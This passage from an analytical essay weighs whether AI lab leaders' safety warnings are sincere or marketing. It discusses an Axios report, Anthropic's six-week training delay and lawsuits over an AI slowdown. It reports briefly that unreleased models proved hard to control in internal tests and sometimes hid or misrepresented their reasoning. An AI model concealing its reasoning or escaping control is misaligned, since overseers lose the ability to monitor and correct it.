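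Five days later, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and the most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some thought the companies should stop training new models.

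Liu (2026) asked in *模型太强而不敢发布”？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, whether this was "a warning or marketing". A story about secret models too powerful to release does not hurt a company's reputation for having the best technology. But the sources also accused executives of being out of touch with the risks and feared that the executives would choose profit over safety. The companies probably did not want those claims published. The anonymous sources risked less than Coxon did, though after OpenAI's dismissals in October they had reason to fear for their jobs.

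Outsiders can confirm that the companies have much stronger systems than they sell, because unreleased models have proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other mathematical problems. But neither company has published the tests in which models escaped control or concealed their reasoning, so outsiders cannot check those claims. Liu suggested that openness about research would do more for public trust than further warnings.

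### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The delay is harder to dismiss as marketing than a warning alone, because Anthropic gave up development time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

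If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay is almost half of it. But the company could use the time for other research, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready to start training sooner. A company waiting for computer chips could also call the delay a safety measure. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check whether it was ready and publish what they find.

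The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants to require. Amodei's description of the company's pace also suggests that it isn't slowing down much. On the day of the listing, he told CNBC that AI progress was like a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and that Anthropic might drive at 90.

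Shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, but on the day of the essay they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, adding more than $100 billion to the company's value. The delay can't be the whole reason for the rise, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If investors do reward a company for holding back, delays would still make its models safer, but they would cost the company less, and outsiders could infer less from them about its sincerity.

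### Lawsuits from two directions

The warnings have also brought the companies legal trouble. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less.

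Each company may slow down on its own, so the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to do so. In his essay, Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

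On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Claims Journal (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

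A company whose warnings were only marketing could not tell the court that its leaders had exaggerated without contradicting what it had told the public and, in Anthropic's case, its investors. A sincere company could more easily reply, as Amodei already has, that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work and that the right choices can make it very small.

Legal risk makes warnings more believable, because a company that doesn't mean them has more reason to keep quiet. But honest companies also have more reason to keep quiet. If their lawyers advise them to stop discussing dangers in public, the public will hear fewer warnings, though those that remain may be more reliable.

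### What would settle it

The evidence from the autumn best fits the view that the labs' leaders mostly believe their warnings and also profit from them. It fits poorly with the view that the warnings are just an act, mainly because of what employees have said and given up. Whether a particular warning is true has to be judged from the tests.

| Observation | What it would support | Does it exist? |
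|---|---|---|
| Staff give up money or jobs to repeat the warning | Sincerity | Yes, Coxon resigned |
| A company slows down before its competitors agree to | Sincerity | Partly: Anthropic delayed training, and OpenAI paused some of its own after the Hugging Face attack |
| A company plays down the danger when speaking to investors | Fear is not how it attracts them, though its candour is in doubt | Yes, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus |
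| Messages show staff choosing alarming words to increase sales | Marketing | None known |
| A company seeks rules that burden small competitors more than itself | Regulatory capture | Not in Anthropic's main proposals, which target frontier companies |
| Independent tests confirm the danger | Truth | Yes for building exploits; no for extinction or for the unreleased models in the Axios report |

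Internal messages would be the most direct evidence of motive, and the lawsuits could reveal some if they get far enough that the companies have to hand over documents. Anthropic's behavior if it falls behind would also be informative, because a six-week delay is easier for a company in the lead than for one that is losing customers to a competitor.
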